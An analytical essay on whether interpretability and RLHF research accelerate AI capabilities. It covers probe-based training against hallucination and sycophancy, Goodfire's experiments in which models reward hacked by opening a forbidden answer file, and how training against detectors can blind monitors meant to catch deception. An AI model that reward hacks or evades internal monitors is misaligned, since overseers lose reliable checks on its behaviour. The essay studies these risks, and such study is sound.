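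Neither comparison shows that the team needed Gemma's internals. A small model that reads only the text, trained on the same Gemini labels, might also have worked as a judge while using little compute. Because Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the results, any systematic errors it makes could affect both, although the team checked some of its decisions by hand.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later project also from Goodfire, provides better evidence that using a model's internals in training can do something simpler methods can't. It studied models that training on preference data had made sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. No single training example caused the problem, and methods that changed only the data or the training objective failed to fix it. Penalising the models for relying on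 an internal representation of sycophancy made them less sycophantic while preserving their general abilities, at sizes from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

### Are fewer hallucinations a safety gain?

Reducing hallucinations prevents some harm directly, since people act on false medical or legal claims. The training doesn't seem to have made Gemma more knowledgeable. The trained model scored about the same as the original on ten standard benchmarks, and the largest change was a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also made almost exactly as many claims per answer as the original, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less.

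But a model's usefulness also depends largely on its reliability. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the model has a 10% chance of making a false claim that ruins the result. The model will complete the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Cutting the error rate by 58% raises that to about 65% (0.958¹⁰), with no new knowledge. A company could then sell the model for work it was previously too unreliable to do.

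That calculation wrongly treats every avoided error as a correct answer. The monitoring caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. A retraction is mostly a safety benefit, because it warns the user that a claim is unreliable but leaves the task without an answer. Corrections also improve capabilities because they supply the answer. Methods that mainly teach models to admit ignorance would therefore favor safety over capabilities more than methods that mainly teach them to be right, but developers have more commercial reason to want models that are right.

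The same ambiguity applies to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. According to Booth, ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, and using a probe to penalise cheating reduced this to near zero. The difference carried over to chess puzzles, where models without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models with it.

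A model that cheats whenever it can is both dangerous and a poor product. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, counts preventing reward hacking as both safety and capabilities work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Goodfire's two results provide little evidence about the harder problem of a model that deliberately deceives its overseers. Gemma's false claims were mistakes, and the researchers could check them against the web.

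### How training use could worsen the balance

Companies have a stronger reason to buy or copy a training method that makes models more reliable than to commission an audit, because the method can pay for itself, while an audit costs money and may delay a release. Each improvement in interpretability could then improve their products. McGrath sees this as good for the field because researchers can measure their progress by whether their tools make training produce the desired results. Olah had expected this kind of practical use to help capabilities too.

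A commenter on Nanda's post objected that Goodfire seemed to be planning to sell leading AI companies help with training their models. The commenter couldn't see how else investors expected to make a return on a company they valued at over a billion dollars. Nanda thought this would be a bad business. He wrote that there were only about five possible customers, and they would have to adapt any method to their own systems. He didn't expect any of them to pay more than about $25 million for something it could rediscover. By November, Goodfire was renting its interpretability tools to other AI companies, though Booth doesn't name the companies.

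Nanda's argument should reassure Goodfire's critics more than people worried about capabilities, because if leading companies can reproduce the method cheaply, it can speed up their work whether or not Goodfire earns anything. He also argued that using a model's internals would be a "massive pain" in these companies' highly optimised training software, so they would do it only for major gains. Another commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days at most, and Nanda accepted that adding a probe's score to the reward would be only "fairly annoying".

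The other danger is losing interpretability as a check independent of training, because optimising a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised this objection in 2022, and in 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique". The loss would matter most for deception, where behavioural tests are weakest. Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested to see how the model might behave when it didn't recognise a test. If a company had already trained a model against a detector for such representations, it would have less reason to believe a reassuring result.

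Using interpretability tools in training could speed up AI capabilities and make the tools less reliable, and both effects matter when comparing the research's benefits to safety and capabilities. Suppose that interpretability research would otherwise bring reliable safety tools forward by twelve months and powerful AI forward by three, shrinking the gap between them by nine months. If using the tools in training brought powerful AI forward by another four months, and damaged the tools enough to delay safety progress by six, the gap would instead widen by one month.

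The balance of these dangers depends on how the tools are used. Nanda speculates that using internals purely for capabilities, such as teaching a model to write tidier code, would damage audits much less than using them to make a model safe. If so, the uses that sound most like safety research may threaten the held-out check most, while openly commercial uses mostly add to capability spillover. Using internals to prevent reward hacking could do both, because companies want models that don't reward hack, and training them this way might also make their deception harder to detect.

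### Keeping some tools for testing

McGrath responds by proposing one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, so he suggests sparse autoencoders and similar methods. A company needs to test a model thoroughly only once before releasing it, so it can use slower methods for testing. These might include activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model's internals.

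Nanda calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing. He also recognises that keeping some tools out of training may not be enough, since tools that depend on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts could fail together. He says he doesn't know whether training against a probe would damage activation oracles. The separation also breaks down if a company keeps retraining its model until the reserved tools find nothing, because it is then, in effect, using them for training.

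### Does the probe still work afterwards?

Goodfire's other reply is that its probes kept working. After training Gemma, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. The probes were just as good at choosing successful repairs, which suggests that the desired behaviour was easier for Gemma to learn than fooling the probes. In its summary of *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire describes this as encouraging for the use of interpretability in both training and evaluation, but calls it "only a first data point". The comparison used a single training run, and the team thought more optimisation could plausibly change the result.

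The later experiments had more mixed results. Fel and colleagues used internal representations to reduce reward hacking, sycophancy and harmful output. The original probe stayed largely reliable in some set-ups but became substantially less reliable in others, even though the bad behaviour had declined. In most settings, the researchers could restore monitoring by fitting a new probe of the same simple kind.

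This is a good reason to reject the claim that training on internals always ruins monitoring. It's less reassuring about deception, because fitting a new probe requires known examples of bad behavior. Researchers can collect examples of a model opening a forbidden file, but they may have none of a deception that nobody has caught. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and Booth reports that the company has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of leading ones. Thomas Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the probes more accurate, but more accurate probes wouldn't necessarily survive training better.

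### A design with separate beliefs and desires

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes defends a different version of this kind of training, but agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He makes an exception for tools good enough to detect every bad thought, which he thinks are unlikely.

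Byrnes bases his own proposal on the human brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to the contents of a person's beliefs, which makes it a kind of interpretability system. But he thinks the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs to predict the world better and desires in response to rewards. The reward therefore doesn't directly alter the beliefs that the reward system responds to.

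Byrnes admits that indirect failures remain possible and that human compassion isn't fully robust either. He calls the design a "not-obviously-doomed research direction". The design offers little support for Goodfire's present work, because language models don't have the separation it relies on. Goodfire's frozen copy protects the activations that the probe reads during training, but anyone monitoring the finished model has to read activations that training has changed, unless they also keep the frozen copy running. One commenter suggested confining reward updates to the parameters responsible for desires, but didn't know whether a competitive model could have such parameters.

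### Who has to show that the detectors survive?

Nanda makes the broadest case for continuing the research. He points out that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what people want, and he sees no fundamental reason developers should be free to train on behaviour but never on internals. Some goals may be much easier to specify using a model's internals, such as getting it to act for the right reasons rather than behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He doesn't know whether using internals to train leading models would be good overall, and thinks researchers should find out.

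He also questions how much there is to lose. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards as experimental, with no safety decision depending on it. Black-box tools usually did better in the controlled audits, which supports his view. But a check can be worth protecting before it works well, especially if future models reveal less in their answers. His argument is strongest for small experiments, because researchers can use them to learn which methods damage which tools without putting a leading model at risk.

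Another commenter replied that developers need some detector that training hasn't touched. Developers who train on behaviour can still check a model's internals, but those who train on internals have no deeper level left to check. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any technique that seemed to solve reward hacking unless somebody had already shown that it made their detectors unreliable, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on the technique's critics.

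Nanda answered that interpretability is many techniques, and that some may keep working when others fail. He thought independent researchers could easily test for damage even if Goodfire never did, and called this a high priority. They can do so on open models such as Gemma, but only the companies that train the leading closed models can test those, and these companies would also profit from the method.

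## Does interpretability speed deployment by making AI seem trustworthy?

Interpretability could speed up AI development without directly improving any model. If an explanation leads a bank or hospital to trust a system it would otherwise have rejected, the developer earns more money, which it can spend on training more capable models. This could happen even if the explanation were wrong, as long as the buyer believed it.

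For interpretability to speed up AI capabilities through deployment, explanations have to raise trust, and that trust has to open regulated or high-stakes work that was closed to AI. The new customers then have to bring in enough revenue to fund capabilities sooner. Several experiments have tested whether explanations raise trust. The evidence that trust opens new markets comes mostly from people who build AI or sell interpretability tools, and measurements of how much revenue depends on trust are hard to find.

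### Markets closed to opaque systems

In addition to citing the law on mortgage decisions, Amodei says opacity keeps AI out of some safety-critical and financial uses, because developers can't fully set the limits of a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Anthropic plans to use interpretability to seek a commercial advantage, especially in industries that highly value explanations, and he tells competitors who dislike this to invest more in interpretability themselves.

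The legal barrier may be lower than it sounds. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in algorithmic decisions (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*). Neither rule requires explaining what each part of a neural network does. Equifax, a credit bureau, has marketed a neural network for credit scoring designed to produce the reasons lenders need. This is a fairly clear case of explainability opening a regulated market, but Equifax did it by restricting the network's design, not by reverse-engineering a trained model. It's hard to find an equally clear case for mechanistic interpretability.

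Goodfire sells interpretability tools, but its *On Optimism for Interpretability* says only that, in the future, tracing how a model reached a medical or financial answer "may be key to deploying AI models in production environments."

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the lack of cases. They argue that medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of the field's findings because the people responsible can't certify that the findings are valid. In one example, two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. A hospital relying on either study would have had no way of knowing this.

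Lan and colleagues' evidence is about how reliable the findings are, not about what hospitals or carmakers have bought. But if they are right that these buyers don't trust mechanistic interpretability, it can't be speeding up deployment much in these fields yet. They propose that researchers continually check one another's results and develop shared standards. This would give people better reasons to trust the findings, but it would also remove the distrust that currently limits the findings' commercial effect.

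### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Trust in an AI system is warranted when the explanation of it is accurate and the system is safe enough for the job. An accurate explanation of an unsafe system should make people trust that system less. If explanations helped people judge AI systems, they would make people more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones.

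Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51.1% accurate on their own and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate.

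Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers and paid them bonuses for correct answers. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the recommendation.

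On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and also showing them highlighted words made no significant difference (88%). Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were so obvious that people learned to rely on it less. Explanations written by a person worked no better than the AI's on the reviews, so the low quality of the AI's explanations probably wasn't the only problem.

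Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, using a much simpler model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants could see the formula. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

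In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The difference was fairly small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, calculated from the published test statistics. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out the apartment's odd layout, so participants had probably been too absorbed in the formula to notice the layout.

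Seeing the formula didn't make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, though relying on it more would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, they reported 0.25 points more confidence on a five-point scale in a simple, visible formula than in a complex, hidden one, but their estimates were just as far from the predictions of either. This counts against the idea that transparency always makes people rely on AI more, since here it only made a serious error easier to miss.

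Explanations from language models are more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an imaginary chatbot that was right half the time. The answers included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

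| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, people agreed with the wrong answers more often than the right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both. Participants rated the explanations for wrong and right answers almost equally, at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers but reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

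These figures also suggest why a company might add explanations even if they sometimes mislead people. An explanation gained 11.0 percentage points of agreement when the chatbot was right and 4.6 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability q, adding an explanation changes the user's accuracy by

11.0q − 4.6(1 − q)

percentage points. This is positive whenever q is above about 0.29, so explanations would improve average accuracy for almost any useful product. At 95% accuracy, explanations would do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer were more than 45 times as costly as rejecting a right one. That's unlikely for trivia, but quite possible for a medical dose or a power grid. The exact numbers come from unusually hard questions and wouldn't carry over to other tasks, but the conflict between average accuracy and rare, costly errors probably would.

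Theta's explanations gave reasons to believe an answer but didn't describe how the model had produced it. Chatbots usually give such reasons without being asked. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because people prefer detailed answers and developers train models on those preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Today's chatbots therefore already gain much of the trust that explanations can bring. Interpretability would increase that trust only by persuading people who don't accept the chatbot's own explanation.

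Interpretability could also reduce trust by revealing faults in a model's explanations. Three of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. People agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. A tool that showed when a model's stated reasons weren't its real ones might lower trust in a similar way, if users could understand the warning.

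### From trusting an answer to deploying a system

A hospital choosing a diagnostic system can ask specialists to inspect it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found that specialists also trusted explanations too much, though they should be harder to mislead than online workers judging single answers. The researchers gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes and a tool that showed how much each input mattered. They had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of some high earners to 38, which made the model predict unusually high incomes at that age. Only 4 of the 11 noticed this, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under several different names.

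In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, participants leaned towards deploying a model even when they noticed something suspicious about it. They did so even when researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though more experienced participants did this less.

This is the closest evidence that explanations lead people to deploy systems they shouldn't, but it can be read two ways. The presence of an explanation may have reassured people, whatever it contained. Or they may have wanted to deploy the model anyway, in which case the explanation had little effect. Data scientists also may not make the final decision to deploy, and a bank's lawyers or a hospital's safety board may be more cautious.

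Mechanistic explanations are harder to check than the charts in Kaur's study. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. A research team claims to have found the components that do the reasoning. Auditors repeat the experiments and get similar results, but then notice that the team measured only how probable the model considered the label "urgent". That probability can rise without the model favouring "urgent" over the alternative, because both labels may have gained at the expense of irrelevant words. The auditors therefore recalculate using

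Δℓ = z(urgent) − z(non-urgent)

where z is the raw score the model gives each label. Several components that had looked important now have almost no effect, or the opposite one, so the auditors reject the study as a basis for clinical decisions.

The model in this example may be safe and may diagnose heart attacks very well, but the explanation gives the hospital no good reason to think so. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigour. Charbel-Raphaël's doubts about interpretability's power to predict are relevant too, because a hospital needs to know how the model will handle new patients. An explanation of past decisions is useful to the hospital only if the same mechanism will operate on those patients.

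### Adoption without interpretability

Millions of people ask chatbots about their health, as Kim's team points out, though nobody can fully explain how the chatbots work. Companies and governments were already using machine learning in hiring, medicine and criminal justice before sparse autoencoders were available for language models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. According to Goodfire, OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt "off", but the company released it anyway and learned of the problem from users.

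In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, concedes that people can get "really, really far" while treating AI as a black box. His concession is more credible because his company would benefit if customers thought interpretability essential. He thinks AI that runs power grids or makes large investments will need more than tests and a good track record. But like LeCun, he also points to early steam engines, which started the Industrial Revolution even though they sometimes exploded. If AI follows the same pattern, it will be widely adopted first, and understanding will make it safer later.

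Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to trust an AI system, and that interacting with the system as a black box is both necessary and sufficient. The spread of chatbots is consistent with this, since users try them, find them useful and keep using them.

Adoption so far can't show whether interpretability would speed deployment in fields that have refused opaque systems. Those fields may be small compared with the markets AI has already entered, or they may include some of the most valuable work. Even if they do, a long record of reliable performance might persuade buyers without interpretability. Interpretability would then speed up their decision by no more than the time needed to build that record.

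### Can well-founded trust increase risk?

Supporters of interpretability can reply that safety work should produce well-founded trust. If a hospital adopts a diagnostic system because a reliable inspection found it safe, patients benefit, and it would be odd to count the adoption against the inspection. Better tools might also have helped OpenAI's testers trace their vague unease about ChatGPT to a specific fault, which could have delayed a bad release. Amodei expects AI to become central to the economy and national security, and considers it basically unacceptable for people to know so little about how it works. If companies are going to deploy these systems anyway, inspecting them first can only help, provided the companies act on the results.

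This reply is weaker when buyers would otherwise have refused the systems. In a hypothetical case, developers offer 100 systems for high-stakes work, 10 of which have a dangerous fault. Buyers can't tell which ones, so they accept only 20, including on average 2 faulty ones. If an audit then catches 70% of the faults and buyers accept every system that passes, they deploy 93 systems, 3 of them faulty. People are right to trust each deployed system more, because the share with a dangerous fault has fallen from 10% to about 3%, but the number of dangerous systems in use has risen from 2 to 3.

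In general, let r be the share of systems that buyers would accept without an audit and d the share of faulty systems that the audit catches. If the audit never rejects a sound system and buyers accept everything that passes, it reduces the number of dangerous deployments only when

d > 1 − r

Companies release almost every consumer chatbot they finish, so even a weak audit would reduce dangerous deployments if they acted on it. They may not act on it. Anthropic reportedly released Claude Opus 4.7 without fully resolving a worrying interpretability result. Where buyers reject nearly all AI because they can't tell how it works, an audit has to be nearly perfect to reduce dangerous deployments. In the *AuditBench* experiments, the best tool found the planted fault in 58% of runs. If real audits did no better, they would reduce dangerous deployments only where buyers already accepted more than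 42% of what developers offered.

That was a black-box tool, and the inequality applies to any safety test that buyers believe. Someone who opposes interpretability because it would open new markets should also worry about good behavioural tests. The objection specific to interpretability is that people may trust it more than its accuracy warrants. The data scientists who leaned towards deployment despite nonsensical explanations are some evidence for this, but nobody seems to have compared how much buyers trust a mechanistic audit with how much they trust an equally accurate behavioural test.

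### How much the extra revenue could speed up capabilities

Even if interpretability opened large markets, the effect on capabilities might be modest. Assume that the new customers permanently raise a developer's budget for training compute by a proportion m. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor g, as before, the larger budget brings capabilities forward by roughly

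365 × ln(1 + m) / (ln g + ln 5)

days. If g is between 3 and 6, a 10% larger budget brings them forward by 10 to 13 days, and a budget twice as large by two and a half to three months. These gains happen once and don't accumulate every year, because compute was going to keep growing anyway. If the same research brought reliable safety tools forward by more than three months, it would still narrow the gap between safety and capabilities, at least as far as this source of money is concerned.

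The estimate could be too high because developers compete for a limited supply of chips. If several gained customers at once, part of the extra money would only raise chip prices. The estimate also assumes that developers would spend the same share of new revenue on training as they do of current revenue, though serving hospitals and banks also takes chips.

But it could also be too low, because investors often pay for training long before the revenue arrives. If they expect interpretability to get AI adopted in finance and medicine, they may fund that training now. Capabilities would then advance faster before any bank or hospital had bought a system, even if the interpretability tools later turned out not to work.

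## What does the commercial success of RLHF show about dual-use safety research?

Nobody knows what would happen if interpretability became very profitable, but RLHF, another kind of safety research, already has become so. From 2017 onwards, researchers worried about dangerous AI did much to develop this method, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. By early 2023 it had helped turn language models into one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. People in AI safety still disagree about whether developing it was a mistake.

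### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people to judge its actions and train it towards the ones they liked. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered this impractical, because human judgements are expensive and training needs many of them. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and set out to show that it could work. His manager there, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people rather than simulated ones.

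Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers by giving each clip a score R, so that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

The robot or game player then trained to earn high predicted scores. People judged less than 1% of its interactions, and a robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of one person's judgements.

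"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was meant to address the danger that an AI system's objectives might differ from people's values. But the paper also noted that reinforcement learning had mostly succeeded on tasks with a ready-made score, and that overcoming this limit "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The gain in capabilities was therefore foreseeable from the start.

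An early attempt to use RLHF on language models in 2017 was unpromising. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, built a larger team that got it working by 2019. OpenAI then applied it to GPT-3, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

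The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

RLHF mainly made the small model better at using what it already knew to do what customers asked. It didn't make the model more knowledgeable than one over 100 times its size. On a test of truthfulness, the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size, and RLHF initially lowered its scores on several standard language tests. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short commentary, noted soon afterwards that the improvement in doing what customers asked was enough to interest people who cared only about performance.

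John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that his team next trained GPT-3.5, a stronger model than GPT-3, to hold conversations. He found this easier than training a model to complete text helpfully, because the people supplying the data had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

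### Christiano's defence

Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He accepted that it made AI more useful and profitable, but thought it wasn't yet very important commercially because supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers, worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought somebody else would almost certainly have developed it by then. In general, he expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities by accident, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

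Christiano also thought harder alignment work needed RLHF. In one proposal, called debate, AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge questions the person couldn't judge alone. To build such a system, researchers first have to know how to train a model on scarce human judgements. A known weakness of RLHF is that people may reward answers that look good but aren't. He thought researchers would learn more about this weakness from working systems than from arguing about hypothetical ones.

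This is the strongest part of his case, but he later conceded that the timing had been bad. He had expected methods like debate to start working on models much smaller than GPT-3, and his estimate of the size needed was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have let others develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that suited small models. He found this the most convincing argument that his research had achieved little.

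Long after publishing the defence, Christiano added what he called a wild guess about the harm. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are at least consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

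### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found the defence baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF deserved most of the credit for that success because it was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

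Christiano answered that other differences mattered more. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and trained for conversation, and its underlying model, GPT-3.5, was better. The public also hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and would soon have found out anyway.

Christiano objected more broadly to how Habryka assigned causes. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the invention of transformers and the release of GPT-3 all affected investment too. Christiano argued that if each gets about as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total will far exceed the amount by which investment could have varied.

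That objection is weaker than it looks. Someone pointed out that if a company needed both its founders, each founder's effect equals the company's whole impact, so their separate effects add up to twice that impact. Christiano also noticed that the variances of independent effects add up, but their sizes don't. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

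Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment and that the race might have large effects.

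These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, whereas Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his own research. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. If that share applies to his estimate in weeks, RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. To be worthwhile by the relative test, it would have needed to bring reliable safety methods forward by more than that, or by more than a few days if Christiano is right.

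### The facts behind the disagreement

How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success depends on how good ChatGPT would have been without it. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only to imitate contractors' examples, and people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That is a clear lead, because two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. The result counts against Christiano's claim that supervised training worked nearly as well.

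But Christiano was thinking of a better kind of supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate the model outputs that people rated highest. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 this way before ChatGPT, and he thought it was only modestly worse than its RLHF successor. Schulman's account fits this fairly well. He told Patel that one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, but that several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT. He added that this would have been difficult and would have looked a bit like reinforcement learning.

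Some people would call text-davinci-002's training a form of RLHF, since it also rewards outputs that people rate highly. If they are right, Christiano's alternative to RLHF is partly RLHF, and the alternative's success doesn't show that the underlying research was unimportant.

Average ratings may also understate the difference. Habryka argued that a chatbot's commercial viability depends on how rarely it embarrasses its owner. His example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney behaved much worse than ChatGPT, and some people believed it had been trained without RLHF. Others in the discussion thought instead that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly.

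Nielsen (2023) sides with Habryka in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" and compares it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random. He thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users easily provoked into saying terrible things. This probably exaggerates RLHF's importance, because OpenAI could have released a model with good supervised training, which would have behaved much better than Tay.

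Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how soon others would have developed RLHF. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited ten papers from the previous six years on learning from human ratings or rankings, and they followed the same basic approach as some of that work. They claimed credit mainly for making that approach work with large neural networks. Christiano was confident that Schulman's team would have built RLHF or something equally good.

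Habryka wasn't impressed, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have declined if someone had warned him about the commercial effects. He wanted examples from organisations that Christiano's circle hadn't influenced, which are hard to find. Anthropic used RLHF early, but former OpenAI staff had founded it. DeepMind described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI and helped lead the project. Google's own chatbots show that others were interested in conversation, though Schulman remembered them as more for fun than for practical tasks.

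ChatGPT's release could have made only a limited difference, because GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 and came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano thought GPT-4 would probably have alerted the public if ChatGPT hadn't. On that assumption, ChatGPT brought the surge of interest forward by at most 15 weeks, and powerful AI probably by less. But this argument doesn't show that RLHF itself had little effect, because OpenAI also used the InstructGPT methods on GPT-4, which would have been a less appealing product without them.

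### Would the delay have lasted?

Christiano also thought avoiding RLHF would have achieved little because people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would then have sped up abruptly once they realised their mistake. Investors who hold back now can also increase spending faster later, because they start from a lower level. He would rather the first training runs for AI that transforms society cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up suddenly. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems that were nearly dangerous, so he placed less value on time gained earlier.

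Suppose avoiding a piece of research delays AI by D weeks at first, and that a share φ of the delay disappears as the field catches up. The lasting delay is then

(1 − φ)D

Christiano thought these effects together would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. If they cancelled three quarters of it (φ = 0.75), an eight-week delay would have only the benefit of a two-week delay.

The size of φ depends on what was holding AI back. Public ignorance can end almost overnight, as ChatGPT showed, and money can follow within months. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so early underinvestment in them is harder to make up. The argument would excuse almost any work on capabilities if people applied it without limits. It is strongest for advances that somebody else is about to make anyway.

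For interpretability, this argument applies most naturally to a sudden insight. If researchers withheld a discovery that made training ten times as efficient, others might find it years later, when developers had far more computing power. The progress it made possible would then come all at once, with more powerful systems and less time to react. Schulman made a similar point to Patel about coordinated pauses, saying he preferred steady, slightly better releases to a "big buildup in potential energy". But a delay followed by a jump can still be worthwhile if people use the extra time to prepare, and whether they do depends much more on laws and institutions than on the research itself.

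### RLHF's record since then

RLHF and related methods have become more important commercially, as Christiano expected. In a 2024 interview with Schulman, Patel said that GPT-4's score on a chess-style rating scale had risen by about 100 points since its release, which means people would prefer the newer version to the original about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, the stage that includes RLHF.

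The safety benefits have been real but limited. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that called for using only the information provided (21% compared with 41%). It also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic. RLHF had made the model more obedient, which improves safety only when the user's request is safe.

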